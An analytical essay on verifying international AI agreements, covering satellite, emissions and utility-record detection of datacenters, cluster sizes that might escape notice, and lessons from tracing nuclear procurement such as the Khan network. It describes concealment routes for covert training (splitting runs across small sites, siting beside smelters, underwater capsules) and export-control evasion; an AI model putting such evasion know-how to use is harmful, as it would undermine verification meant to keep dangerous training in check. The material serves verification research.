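Published attempts to measure a datacenter's heat by satellite have mostly measured the building instead. In 2025 Friedland (2025) was exploring whether Landsat 8's thermal sensor could assess the temperature of datacenters. The widest study so far came a year later. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, started with more than 11,000 datacenters and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. They used temperature data from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid. For each site, they removed seasonal effects and calculated

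temperature rise = temperature in a given month − average over the preceding months.

The land surface was on average 2.07°C warmer when the datacenters started operating than over the previous five years. The increase at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Using a comparison period of between one and ten years made little difference to the result. The average increase was still 1°C at 4.5 km from the sites.

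Andy Masley, who writes about the environmental effects of AI, argues that the study measured the warmth of roofs and car parks. If buildings and paving are 20°C warmer than grass, covering a tenth of a 500-metre pixel with them (about six acres) raises its average by 2°C. He calculates that the waste heat from a 100 MW datacenter, spread evenly over a circle 1.6 km in radius, would come to 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer, as the study found at that distance, would take at least 15. Most of the heat rises or blows away, so he estimates that waste heat accounts for 1–3% of the effect.

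Masley is almost certainly right about the wider area, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary warehouses that could rule out his explanation. He admits he can't explain why the temperature jumps in the month of opening, when construction should have warmed the site gradually. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually fill datacenters with servers over months or years. The opening dates in the database may be inaccurate. His calculation leaves out the cooling equipment, which is the hottest thing on the site and the part an analyst would look for.

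Amenaza Roboto, a team of journalists in Uruguay, tried to separate the heat from running a datacenter from the warming caused by lost vegetation at one 12 MW site in the town of Pando. Its analysis, which the Pulitzer Center published in 2026, used about 33,000 Landsat measurements over 25 years. The site became 2.1°C warmer than its surroundings. The team attributed 0.2°C of this to the background trend, most of the rest to the loss of vegetation, and only 0.32°C to the servers and their cooling. The temperature stayed roughly level for the first 150 metres from the building, while it fell with distance around two nearby warehouses.

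The 0.32°C estimate is less certain than the team's claim of odds below one in a billion suggests. The team left out the years of construction, so its "before" period has neither a building nor servers and its "after" period has both. The statistical model separates the building's effect from the servers' using measures of vegetation and built surface, so warming from a feature it doesn't include, such as an unusually dark roof, would count as server heat. The comparison also involves only one datacenter and two warehouses, and measuring them repeatedly doesn't make up for the small number of buildings.

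Even if the figure is right, it is small. Suppose that single Landsat readings of a site scatter by about 2°C for reasons that have nothing to do with servers. To be reasonably sure of a 0.32°C difference, an analyst would need to average

(2 × 2 / 0.32)² ≈ 156

clear images, which takes almost seven years at one every 16 days. If the effect grew in proportion to power, a 130 MW site would be about 3.5°C warmer and one or two images would do. Larger sites spread their heat over more ground, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

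Analysts learn more from watching a site's cooling equipment than from measuring its temperature. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on spinning fans and vapour. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* counted no running buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico because none had a finished roof or signs of active cooling.

### Substations, gas turbines and utility records

A substation shows how much power a site could draw, and thermal images can show whether it is drawing any. Large transformers lose roughly half a percent of the power passing through them as heat, so one carrying 100 MW gives off about 500 kW from a small area, mostly through its radiators. This loss falls steeply when the load drops. SatVu's claim that it can spot busy substations is therefore one of its more believable ones.

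Some datacenters generate their own power, which hides them from the grid operator but produces exhaust. The simple gas turbines that can be installed quickly turn little more than a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a datacenter running on them releases almost three times as much heat in total as it would on grid power. The turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns in hot air.

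Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used these gases to follow the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. The plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the datacenter. By August 2026 it had 69 turbines, most of them on trailers. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide over most of North America every hour, but its pixels are 2 by 4.5 km, so one image shows little. The researchers rotated the images so that the wind blew in the same direction in all of them, then averaged two weeks of images to line up the plumes and cancel random noise. They also subtracted the pollution pattern from before the turbines arrived, because Memphis produces a lot of its own pollution.

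They tested the method on seven American power plants with monitors in their chimneys. It underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they scaled up their results for Southaven by that amount. They first detected a plume in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour, give or take 220. Emissions mostly grew from then on, averaging 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026. That is around 19 times what the plant's permit implies for the 41 permanent turbines it is supposed to have, all with equipment to remove the gases.

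This is strong evidence that the turbines were running. Emissions also rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that some turbines stood idle at first. But Epoch AI estimates that the first cluster started in October 2025, about two months before the satellite signal appeared. The satellite data also can't show how much electricity the plant produced. Gauld and colleagues estimate 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour by dividing emissions by the full capacity of the turbines without filters. If those turbines ran at half power, the true figure would be twice as high.

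The method works only because the plant pollutes so much. The researchers say they would have detected nothing if it had emitted the permitted 47 kilograms an hour. A gas-fired power station next door emitted about 21 kilograms an hour throughout. A government hiding a datacenter could install the filters or connect to the grid.

Utility records would be better evidence than any of these images. Koopmanschap and Barten say to look for a high, steady load that barely changes between day and night. An office complex might use 10 MW for 12 hours and 3 MW overnight, an average of 65% of its peak, while a busy datacenter's average is much closer to its peak. Aluminium smelters and some chemical plants also have flat loads, so this pattern can narrow the list of suspected sites but can't confirm that one is a datacenter. Distinguishing AI training from other computing requires different evidence.

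The records also belong to the utility, and in many countries the government that might be hiding the datacenter controls the utility. A builder who expects someone to check the records can put the datacenter next to a large existing customer. A 30 MW datacenter on the grounds of a 600 MW smelter would raise the site's consumption by 5%, which is less than a change in the smelter's output might.

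### Uranium plants and chips compared

Electricity use puts nuclear plants and AI clusters on one scale. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kWh for each SWU, so the 5,000 SWU needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year take

5,000 × 50 kWh / 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kW

on average. Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kWh per SWU, fifty times as much, which gives 1.4 MW. The table converts these figures to chips at 1.3 kW per H100.

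| Facility | Average power or heat | H100s with the same power |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | 29 kW | about 20 |
| Diffusion plant, one bomb a year | 1.4 MW | about 1,100 |
| Older Yongbyon reactor, about one bomb a year | 25 MW of heat | about 19,000 |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 100,000 |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant at its peak | about 2,000 MW | about 1.5 million |

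The centrifuge plant uses 29 kW, as much power as three AI servers. Crude machines and air conditioning would raise this, but even ten times as much would be only 290 kW, about what a supermarket uses. Someone who knows exactly where to look may still see the plant's heat, as with the warm corner of the Yongbyon hall in 2014, but the heat doesn't help find the plant among thousands of other buildings.

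A frontier cluster is much more like the old diffusion plants. The 100,000 H100s draw about 90 times the power of the one-bomb diffusion plant, though nobody built diffusion plants that small. By July 2026 the computers at Colossus 2 needed nearly 1 GW, almost half as much power as the Portsmouth diffusion plant, which was built to supply a superpower's arsenal and reactors. Facilities like these need high-voltage lines or their own power station, and they must get rid of their heat.

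A small site can achieve more in uranium enrichment than in AI training. A centrifuge plant that draws 29 kW can enrich enough uranium for a bomb every year, but 20 H100s would take about 55 years to train GPT-4. This follows from Patel and Nishball's estimate that 100,000 H100s could train it in four days, which is 400,000 chip-days. At that rate, 1,100 chips would need only a year, and at 1.4 MW their heat and electricity use would look like a hospital's.

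## How small must a cluster be to go unnoticed?

An AI cluster that nobody is trying to hide probably stops looking unusual from above somewhere between 3 and 10 MW, or roughly 2,000 to 8,000 H100s. The evidence for this range is thin, and a state that worked hard at concealment might hide something much larger. In the most detailed analysis, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined what an observer could still notice as a cluster shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100.

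### From 100,000 chips to 100

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 130 to 150 MW for its computers alone, and rows of cooling towers or chillers to remove the heat, so few ordinary buildings look like it. The sites an analyst might mistake for it are mostly other large datacenters or, in electricity records, heavy industry. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that satellites, aircraft and electricity records would all work for finding a cluster of this size if nobody is hiding it.

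The 10 MW assumed for 10,000 chips is a little low. Engineers usually remove that much heat with tall cooling towers on the ground or with large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a building a fraction of that size would stand out.

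The electricity use of a 10 MW site is less distinctive, because many other customers draw that much around the clock, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. American energy officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 datacenters above 10 MW, with 70% confidence. Pilz and Heim warned that this is likely an undercount, because their data missed some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. The estimate also predates most of the current building boom.

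A cluster of 1,000 chips, drawing about 1 MW, has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building, as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets do. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or nearly 180,000, have central chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 datacenters above 1 MW worldwide, although the estimates they use would strictly allow as few as 335. Photographs from aircraft might still help a little, but the country being watched can refuse permission to fly.

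A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and draws about 100 kW. Its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning, and about 2.5 million American commercial buildings (43%) have comparable units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing on the outside identifies a site this small.

### One classifier and four misses

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW rests largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to judge whether a satellite image shows a datacenter. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

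This is weak evidence about large sites, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many the sample contained. If it contained ten, a classifier that catches only three in four large sites would still have a 6% chance of recognising them all. If it contained fifty, recognising them all would be good evidence that the classifier catches at least 94% of large sites.

The four misses are also weak evidence, because a classifier that catches half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range the software starts to fail. The untested range corresponds to clusters of a little over 2,000 to about 7,000 H100s.

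The most important missing number for a real search is how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary building for a datacenter. Even if the search found every datacenter, a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce too many false leads to check. Clymer also tested whether software could recognise sites whose power capacity somebody had already recorded, which is easier than finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but can't show that it is impossible below that, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

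### How small a cluster could break the rules?

Small clusters matter only if they can do something an agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations (a compute threshold). The limit is 10²⁴ in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the other two.

Suppose an H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, half its maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. The computing needed to reach a limit is then

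chip-days = operations / (5 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

which is about 23,000 chip-days for 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long each size of cluster would take.

| Limit on training | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years | 630 years |

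Satellites could help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, since only a very large cluster could exceed it within a year. They would be little help with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed it in just over three weeks, and its cooling equipment would resemble a hospital's.

Scher and colleagues' draft would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. That many chips fill two servers, which together draw a little over 20 kW. They consider datacenters above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think countries could locate large ones within days or weeks. For smaller ones, they would rely on domestic authorities working with international inspectors rather than on satellites. They expect gathering up chips to get harder as the permitted quantity shrinks.

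### Sites that a state hides on purpose

All these sizes apply only if the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective against concealment at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities between those sizes, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Their only upper bound comes from production figures, which leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000.

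These are researchers' judgments, and there is no equivalent of the record of discovered nuclear sites to check them against. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves say it is very uncertain what concealment could achieve.

Researchers have more closely studied underwater datacenters, which are sealed capsules on the seabed cooled by seawater. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. According to Teague and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kW and contained none of the graphics chips used for AI training. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

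Teague and colleagues considered what it would take to train a model underwater on 100,000 H100s. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which means 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and nobody has independently verified a fully submerged capsule that large. They think existing cables could deliver the power, and the sea is well suited to cooling.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a cluster underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix a fault by cleaning or replugging a cable. An underwater operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep raising capsules for repair. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that cared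 more about secrecy than cost or speed would try this, and that hidden sites on land are a likelier way to cheat.

They also think an underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables the site would need. Satellites can track those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Once the site was running, a thermal satellite would probably miss it, because the sea spreads the heat. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick it up, and they might not distinguish its electrical hum from that of a wind farm. Monitors could also miss a site whose owner had laid the cables before an agreement began, although maintenance would probably keep bringing ships back.

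### Less computing for the same model

As training methods improve, smaller clusters come to matter. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Chips are improving too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing they do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year, so a job that needs 130 MW today would fit within 10 MW after

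ln 13 / ln 4.8 ≈ 1.6 years.

If an agreement kept new chips away from a secret project, the project could rely only on better training methods, and the same reduction would take about 2.3 years.

The threefold estimate describes past progress, and future progress could be slower or faster. Better methods may be harder to find without large experiments, which an agreement could limit. Scher and Thiergart worry that progress could instead speed up, because improving training methods is mostly intellectual work that AI systems may automate relatively early. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban on research into training methods would slow it down.

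Better chips also reduce the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Based on Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site in 2028, that much computing would draw about 4.4 MW, well within the range where Clymer's classifier was never tested.

### One training run at many sites

Splitting a training run between many sites could make each one small enough to overlook. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 datacenters of 5,000. Each datacenter would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. The two argue that a government determined to cheat could easily afford such a run even if it cost 30% more than one at a single site.

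Splitting a training run across small sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens. A gigabit internet connection carries about an eighth of a gigabyte a second. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then averaging the copies. Averaging every 100 steps instead of exchanging results at every step cuts the traffic by a factor of about 100, but the copies drift apart between averages, which can make training less efficient.

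*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own datacenters from volunteers who pool computers over the internet, and the companies are far ahead. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters, using a private network fast enough to keep them synchronized. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since trained a 340-billion-parameter model across datacenters, but that it is still unclear how far apart the sites in such large runs can be.

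Volunteer projects have trained much smaller models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public run with a 7.5-billion-parameter model and argues that the field may be further along than many researchers realise. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, but the article says several small datacenters might manage it.

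A secret state project would be more like the companies' projects than the volunteers', since it could use identical chips, employ its own technicians and perhaps lease fast links between sites. The thousandfold gap therefore probably understates what a state could do. Still, going from a few huge datacenters on a private network to 20 small ones that must also stay secret would be a big step, and none of these examples shows that anyone has taken it.

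More sites also give investigators more chances. Suppose that a single site with 100,000 chips has a 90% chance of discovery, so it escapes 10% of the time. If each of 20 smaller sites independently has a 10% chance of discovery, all of them escape

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

of the time, so splitting the run has barely helped. It helps a lot if each site's chance of discovery is only 2%, because all 20 then escape two times in three. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because one informant could expose the whole project, while satellites that can't recognise one 6 MW site probably can't recognise the others. Investigators who did find one would also have to work out that it was more than an ordinary small datacenter.

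For reasons like this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to its main layers of verification, which are devices in or attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

### Will the largest clusters stay visible?

The most capable models will probably keep coming from enormous sites as long as companies are free to build them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one datacenter has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year) since Colossus opened in August 2024. Better training methods don't remove the incentive to grow, because a company with more chips can use the same methods to train a better model. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect, and they think it means that watching the largest users of computing may be enough if governments only care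 about the most capable models at any given time.

Splitting the work wouldn't necessarily make frontier sites small either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could coordinate several datacenters as one cluster, each near power plants with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Each site would still be larger than a cluster of 100,000 H100s. More efficient chips haven't stopped sites from growing. Epoch AI expects the IT power of Google's Omaha site to rise by two-thirds by 2028, even as its chips become far more efficient.

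This is a good argument about companies competing openly, but it is much weaker under an agreement that bans large training runs. Companies that obeyed would stop building ever larger clusters for training. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone who broke the ban to do so covertly, perhaps across many small sites.

The performance effect also doesn't help if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as designing a weapon, that takes less compute to reach each year. If reaching it takes 100,000 H100s today and the requirement falls threefold a year, 10,000 will be enough in about two years and 1,000 in about four. To keep covering that ability, governments would have to lower the compute threshold at the same rate, so a limit that started at 10²⁷ operations would reach 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

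## How did investigators trace nuclear purchases?

A nuclear facility that looks ordinary from above may still need equipment that few companies sell, so governments also watch for those purchases. Trade records have exposed many companies that buy for known nuclear programmes, but they have been much less useful for revealing programmes that nobody suspected. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology for well over a decade before Western governments broke it up, relying more on informants and intercepted messages than on customs records.

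### What a centrifuge plant has to buy

Few states starting a secret enrichment programme can make every part of a centrifuge themselves. *AQ Khan Redux*, by RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimates that the 10,000-centrifuge plant Libya ordered needed about a million parts. According to openDemocracy, Iran paid Khan's network about $3 million for a set of designs but struggled to buy the parts itself, and went back in 1993 for machines and components.

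The hardest part to make is the rotor, the tube that spins. It separates uranium better the faster its wall moves, but a thin tube bursts when the wall speed exceeds about

v = √(strength / density).

For a rotor made of an aluminium alloy with a strength of 460 megapascals (MPa), the speed limit is about 405 metres a second. Maraging steel, a very strong low-carbon steel, can reach 1,950 MPa, which raises the limit to about 490 metres a second even though steel is nearly three times as dense. A centrifuge's theoretical maximum output rises with the fourth power of its speed, so a steel rotor could have a little over twice the output of an aluminium one of the same length. Carbon fibre rotors can spin faster still.

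The speed is also why a centrifuge needs a frequency converter. A rotor 10 cm across with a wall speed of 330 metres a second turns about 1,050 times a second, while mains current alternates only 50 or 60 times a second. The table lists the goods that investigators watch most closely.

| Item | Job in the centrifuge | What export controls cover, roughly | Civil uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel | Rotor parts | Strength of 1,950 MPa or more | Aircraft parts, tooling |
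| Carbon fibre | Faster rotors | Very stiff fibre, or fibre that could hang 235 km of its own length without snapping | Aircraft, sports equipment |
| Frequency converter | Drives the motor | Precise output at 600 cycles a second or more | High-speed machine tools |
| Vacuum pump | Removes air that would slow the rotor | Powerful pumps with an opening of 38 cm or more | Industrial coating, research |
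| Ring magnet | Holds the top of the rotor without touching it | Magnets designed for centrifuge bearings | Similar magnets go into loudspeakers |

### Export controls and how buyers get round them

These limits come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. One of its lists covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as finished rotors, and the other covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Members are supposed to refuse a sale if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in an uninspected nuclear plant or a weapons programme. They tell each other about refusals so that a buyer turned down in one country can't just order from another. Governments also blacklist particular buyers, as the United States does with its Entity List.

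A buyer for a secret programme therefore avoids ordering in its own name. It sets up a shell company, names a false end user (such as an oil firm) and has the goods sent to a port with light checks, where another company forwards them under new paperwork. Margolin (2020) identified 33 foreign companies that had each supplied at least two known buyers for Pakistan's nuclear programme in *Trick of the Trade*, a report for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. A third of the companies were in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or Singapore, which are common places to reroute goods. Some suppliers may not know where their products end up, according to King's College London's *Research opens a window into Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme*.

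Khan's network used all these methods, and it also bought materials that the lists didn't cover.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to act against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, because it wanted to follow what he was doing.

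Khan bought parts for Pakistan through European middlemen and later began selling nuclear technology. Much of what is public about the sales comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which relies heavily on Khan's associate Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. According to the press release, talks about supplying designs to Iran began in 1984 or 1985. Tahir said that about ten years later he shipped Iran two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges, and the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash in two briefcases. Libya approached Khan in 1997.

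By early 2000, British intelligence knew that Khan was discussing sales and was at the centre of an international network, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. That was about 15 years after the first talks with Iran. The agencies then watched for more than three years before they seized anything. Waiting probably helped them identify more members of the network, but it also let equipment through. Tahir said that during this time Pakistan flew uranium gas and some centrifuges directly to Libya.

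The network had many of Libya's parts made at Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told the company that the order, worth about $3.4 million, was for the oil and gas industry. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to supervise the work. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. The factory bought 300 tonnes of ordinary aluminium alloy, which was well below the strength that required an export licence. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers didn't know what they were making. That is plausible, but the prime minister's son part-owned SCOPE's parent company, which gave the police a reason to be lenient.

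SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and spy satellites followed the last consignment to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The ship's owner told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the label said "building materials". On 4 October 2003 Italian authorities searched the ship at Taranto at the request of the CIA and MI6, and removed five containers.

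Satellites could follow a ship, but investigators needed a source to tell them which containers mattered. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reported that the agencies had apparently found a mole in the network, and Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA. Intercepted messages also helped. The Washington Times (2004) described electronic surveillance of Khan and an early October intercept about him and Tahir, from around the time of the seizure.

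The police list of seized parts includes more than 25,000 pieces. Of these, 2,208 are casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order at one casing per machine. The list includes no rotors. Malaysia's nuclear experts looked at photographs of the parts and couldn't confirm that they were for centrifuges. They said the parts could fit many industrial or household products. A customs officer who opened the crates without a tip-off would have had little reason to stop the shipment.

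Even with good intelligence, the agencies missed some of the equipment. Tahir said another supplier's consignment on the same ship went on to Libya, and a shipment of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators reached Libya through Dubai two weeks later. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. The seizure probably hastened the decision but can't have started the process, since Libya had opened talks with Britain and the United States in March. The seizure also led investigators to a workshop near Johannesburg, where, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, they found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges.

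### Following a company through customs records

The IAEA created a trade analysis unit in November 2004, after the Khan affair. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, wrote in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the agency had noticed weak signs of secret nuclear work in Libya but didn't know whether they mattered. The unit looks for mismatches between what states declare and what other records show. It also asks governments and companies to report suspicious enquiries and refused exports. Refused orders show what a buyer wanted, but they never appear in customs records because nothing was shipped. Governments and companies report voluntarily, and by the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached only about 20 states. As of 2009 it didn't regularly receive the refusals that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share with each other.

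Outside researchers mostly start with bills of lading, which name the sender and receiver of each shipment and describe the goods. Commercial firms sell these records in bulk for some countries. Two of the main research groups have been C4ADS and Project Alpha, which King's College London ran from 2011 until the project's head moved to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in early 2020.

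Margolin and Bukharin (2020) published one of the clearest examples of the method, an investigation for C4ADS of a Pakistani company called Kepler Corporation. They began with its imports from 2016 to 2019. Most shipment descriptions were sparse, but one shipment in January 2019 contained six "nuclear safety class 2 valves" at about $2,650 each. The label suggested an engineering standard for nuclear plants, and the price specialised equipment. The record didn't give the valves' size or material, so they couldn't tell whether the valves were on a control list.

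They then looked at who else bought from Kepler's suppliers. Seventy per cent of those suppliers had also sold to companies known to buy for Pakistan's nuclear or missile programmes. The Hong Kong firm that sold the valves had only two other Pakistani customers: a nuclear power station and a company that Project Alpha had named as a probable front for Pakistan's atomic energy commission.

Importers write the same address in many ways, so the researchers converted the addresses in the trade data into map coordinates. They found that Kepler's office was at an address that two companies had used, one blacklisted by the United States and the other by Japan.

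Investigators traced a second company, Pegasus General Trading in the United Arab Emirates, mainly through its biggest customer, a Pakistani engineering firm called NESTACC. Since 2016, Pegasus had sent NESTACC more than 90 shipments, including frequency inverters, which do the same job as frequency converters. The company register didn't list Pegasus's shareholders, but its website registration listed NESTACC. According to the register, Pegasus was incorporated in June 2018, two years after its first recorded shipments, so it may have traded earlier under another registration.

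The United States added all three companies to its Entity List on 16 March 2020, and C4ADS published its analysis the same day. The US government also reported that Pegasus had lied to US inspectors and falsified documents. This is good evidence that C4ADS was looking at the right companies. The shared address and the website are stronger clues than the overlapping suppliers, since a large valve or electronics dealer will have many innocent customers.

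### From one company to a whole country

C4ADS used the same idea to search Pakistan's trade more widely. Margolin started with 55 known buyers for the nuclear programme and found 955 foreign companies that had supplied them. He focused on the 33 that had supplied at least two of those buyers, then looked for their other Pakistani customers with similar purchases and found 46 companies he considered high-risk. The known buyers gave him a starting point, as a tip-off does in a satellite search.

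C4ADS also tested software with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a program that learned to compress and rebuild the records of ordinary shipments. It rebuilt the records of unusual shipments badly, which flagged them for review. Analysts narrowed 4.3 million records to 50 new leads, and the United States blacklisted four of those companies during the project. That 8% success rate is far better than picking importers at random. The other leads may be innocent, or the government may have lacked proof or not yet acted.

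One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a nuclear weapons laboratory and enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, bearings and heat exchangers but did not appear online or in company registers. A search starting from known buyers had missed it because it hadn't traded with any company already linked to the weapons programme. American officials later acted against two of its suppliers.

### What trade records miss

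Customs offices classify goods by tariff codes designed for collecting duties. Code 8504.40, for example, covers frequency converters along with phone chargers and laptop power supplies. Arterburn and colleagues found that searching by such codes did little to identify new suspects. Names are also unreliable. When the team's software compared addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names, it found about 12,000 more shipments by known buyers, roughly doubling the total.

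Many trade records aren't available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* describes one commercial database that covered 17 countries, 13 of them in Latin America, but not China, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Other databases fill some of these gaps, but a government can stop publishing its data, and smuggled goods never appear in it. The network also falsified the paperwork for the *BBC China* cargo, so an analyst reading it would have seen only machinery or building materials.

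The biggest limitation is that C4ADS was looking for new buyers in a programme that was already known. Margolin says unknown programmes are probably much harder to detect. Without a list of known buyers, analysts would have only unusual purchases to go on, and most of those have ordinary explanations.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Even an accurate record of a purchase can mislead. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm across. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers tubes of that strength if they are more than 75 mm across, because they could be made into centrifuge rotors. In September 2002 senior American officials began saying publicly that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy and analysts at the State Department thought the tubes were for rockets,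 but according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the officials spoke as if nobody disagreed.

Those who suspected the tubes were for centrifuges pointed to their high quality and the price Iraq had agreed to pay. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains why neither was good evidence. Inexperienced engineers copying a foreign rocket might well insist on matching it exactly. An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy a higher price for the same tubes than Iraq had agreed to pay.

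The Department of Energy's experts had a simpler argument too. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s. A centrifuge programme would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific parts, and there was no sign that Iraq was seeking them. Suppose it would have needed ten other kinds of part, and intelligence agencies had only a 30% chance of noticing each search. The chance of missing all ten would be

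0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

The searches weren't really independent, because one well-run front company could hide several purchases, but finding none was still strong evidence against centrifuges.

Iraq's secret buying was weak evidence of a nuclear programme, because United Nations sanctions also banned it from importing rocket parts. SCOPE's aluminium was not on any control list, but it went into centrifuges.

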